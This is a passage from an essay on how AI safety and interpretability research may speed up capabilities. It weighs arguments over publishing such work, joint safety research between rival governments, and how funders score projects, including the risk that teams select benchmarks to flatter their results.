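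Other researchers thought the decision comes too late. Casper argued that if work is too risky to publish, it is often better not to do it at all. Nanda also cared more about which projects people choose, and thought trying to track every indirect effect would paralyze the field. He suggested asking whether a result would directly help a capability researcher in a way that doesn't add to the understanding of models. The induction-head study added a good deal of understanding, so it would pass this test, and the test would not have prevented H3.

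### Closed insights and open tools

In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Soares encourages researchers to keep their work closed if it could significantly advance the most capable systems. He would still like them to share it within a network of people from different organizations who have promised not to use it to advance those systems. He admits that secrecy slows research. At the time, he guessed that interpretability was not yet close to producing such work and that the field needed to grow, which would be harder if its research were closed. He also considered it much more important to stop publishing direct capability research.

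One commenter replied that Soares was treating interpretability as a search for big insights, when much of its value lies in tools. Tools get better because thousands of people use them, complain about them and make small changes, as happened with cars and with software libraries for building neural networks. The commenter would accept AI capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if, by then, everyone could easily look inside their models and did so.

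Whether this is a good trade depends on the exchange rate. At Christiano's guess of 10, the harm from six months of faster capability progress cancels the benefit of 60 months of faster safety progress, so the tools would have to double the field's progress over those five years to break even. At an exchange rate of 2, they would need to add only one year of progress.

The two positions are compatible for many projects. A library for training probes improves as people use it and reveals little about how to design a better model. An explanation of why attention works can help a rival after a single reading, and getting it right doesn't require thousands of users. Sharing the library and restricting the explanation would address most of the concerns on both sides. Tools that produce such explanations are harder to decide on, because releasing the tool lets anyone find the insight that its makers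 kept private.

Another commenter worried that if only cautious researchers withhold their findings, the fastest progress may come from teams that share freely and believe that more capable models will be aligned automatically.

The large AI companies keep the designs of their strongest models secret but publish a lot of interpretability research. For example, Google has described the design of its misuse probes, OpenAI has described its weight-sparse models, and Anthropic has described its method for turning activations into text. This pattern fits Soares's order of priorities, though the companies may have other reasons for it. Outsiders can't tell whether the companies screen interpretability findings for their potential to advance capabilities, because they can't see what has been held back.

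### Cooperation between rival governments

Governments that consider joint safety research also worry that a capability gain might help a rival more than it helps them. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares four areas of safety research by four risks. Two concern capability, since joint work could advance the most capable AI systems worldwide or improve a rival's position relative to the leader's. Joint work could also expose sensitive information or give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor in shared software.

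| Area | Advances the global frontier | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes sensitive information | Allows harmful acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying claims about AI systems | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
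| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are the most suitable areas for cooperation. This conclusion is partly based on capability effects, but no area scores worse than "minimal to moderate" on them, and the two capability columns are identical. The highest ratings are for sensitive information and harmful acts. The ratings are the researchers' judgments, and the paper does not estimate how much safety each area would provide.

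Interpretability is not one of the four areas and comes up only indirectly, under infrastructure. There, the researchers cite NNsight, software that gives people access to the internals of openly available models, as an example of a research tool. They think general tools for safety research could also speed up capability research, though perhaps not by much, because so many tools already exist.

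Their reasoning about verification suggests that they would probably rate most interpretability research as less safe. They consider verification fairly safe because it usually confirms a claim that both sides already know, but they warn that some methods could uncover properties unknown even to the developers, and that these could advance capabilities. Most interpretability research is meant to uncover such properties. Partners in a joint project could reduce the risk by agreeing in advance what to look for. The researchers mention the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries may fly over each other's territory only with certified sensors of limited resolution. A probe that checks for one agreed behavior would be similarly limited, unlike an open-ended search through a model's features.

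A government using this framework could judge a discovery differently from a researcher following the minimal-externality rule. If a discovery helps every country equally, it leaves their relative positions unchanged, but the researcher would count the whole gain as an externality. A discovery that only helps a country catch up with the leader does not advance the global frontier, though the leader's government may regard it as the worst outcome.

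### Who does the scoring

Applicants and authors usually judge their own work, as they do on the x-risk sheet. Grant applicants have a reason to emphasize the safety benefit and downplay the capability effect, and they can do this without writing anything false.

A team can make a method look better than it is just by choosing which benchmarks to report. Suppose a method raises safety and capability by 1 point each, and each benchmark has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. A team runs ten safety benchmarks and ten capability benchmarks, then reports only the highest safety gain and the lowest capability gain. On average, it will report that safety rose by 2.5 points and capability fell by 0.5. Even without such selection, a single benchmark determined whether the uplift ratio was positive or negative for the method that Prasad and colleagues tested.

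If a call for proposals doesn't ask about capability effects, a team that measures them spends time and money on a result that can only hurt its application. A funder could change this by treating a missing measurement as an unfavorable result. Teams whose work adds little to capability would then have a reason to publish their measurements, and not publishing would be some evidence that a team's work adds more.

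Schmidt Sciences partly addresses the choice of benchmarks. It warns applicants that it is unlikely to fund a benchmark without a credible argument that the benchmark is valid, such as evidence that it measures the intended property even when developers optimize for it. This makes it harder to win a grant with a benchmark that only tracks capability, but it does not show whether a method raises capability.

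Funders commonly use independent reviewers. NSF usually sends a proposal to three to ten outside experts, and its philanthropic partners in the safety program could only observe the process. AISI assigned sponsors to help shortlisted applicants improve their proposals, then had a panel independent of those sponsors assess the revised proposals. Both arrangements guard against favoritism, but independent reviewers may still not consider capability effects if the criteria leave them out.

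People have independently scored some capability effects, mostly on a small scale. Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in x-risk sheets for other people's papers, and the teams led by Ren and Wang calculated capabilities correlations for other people's benchmarks. Those correlations apply to benchmarks, but a funder needs scores for projects. In *Expert Survey* (2025), which asked specialists about priorities in AI reliability and security research, one respondent worried that better forecasting of AI capabilities would enable dual-use advances that offset its safety benefits. Such a comment can alert a funder to a problem but doesn't show how large it is.

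*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) states that deciding which interpretability research favors safety still has no standard criterion, and that alignment funders do not uniformly screen projects for their correlation with capabilities. The paper proposes a funding mechanism that relies on such screening, but concedes that if the mechanism permits a high correlation and the measurements are weak, it would fund much the same projects as are funded now.
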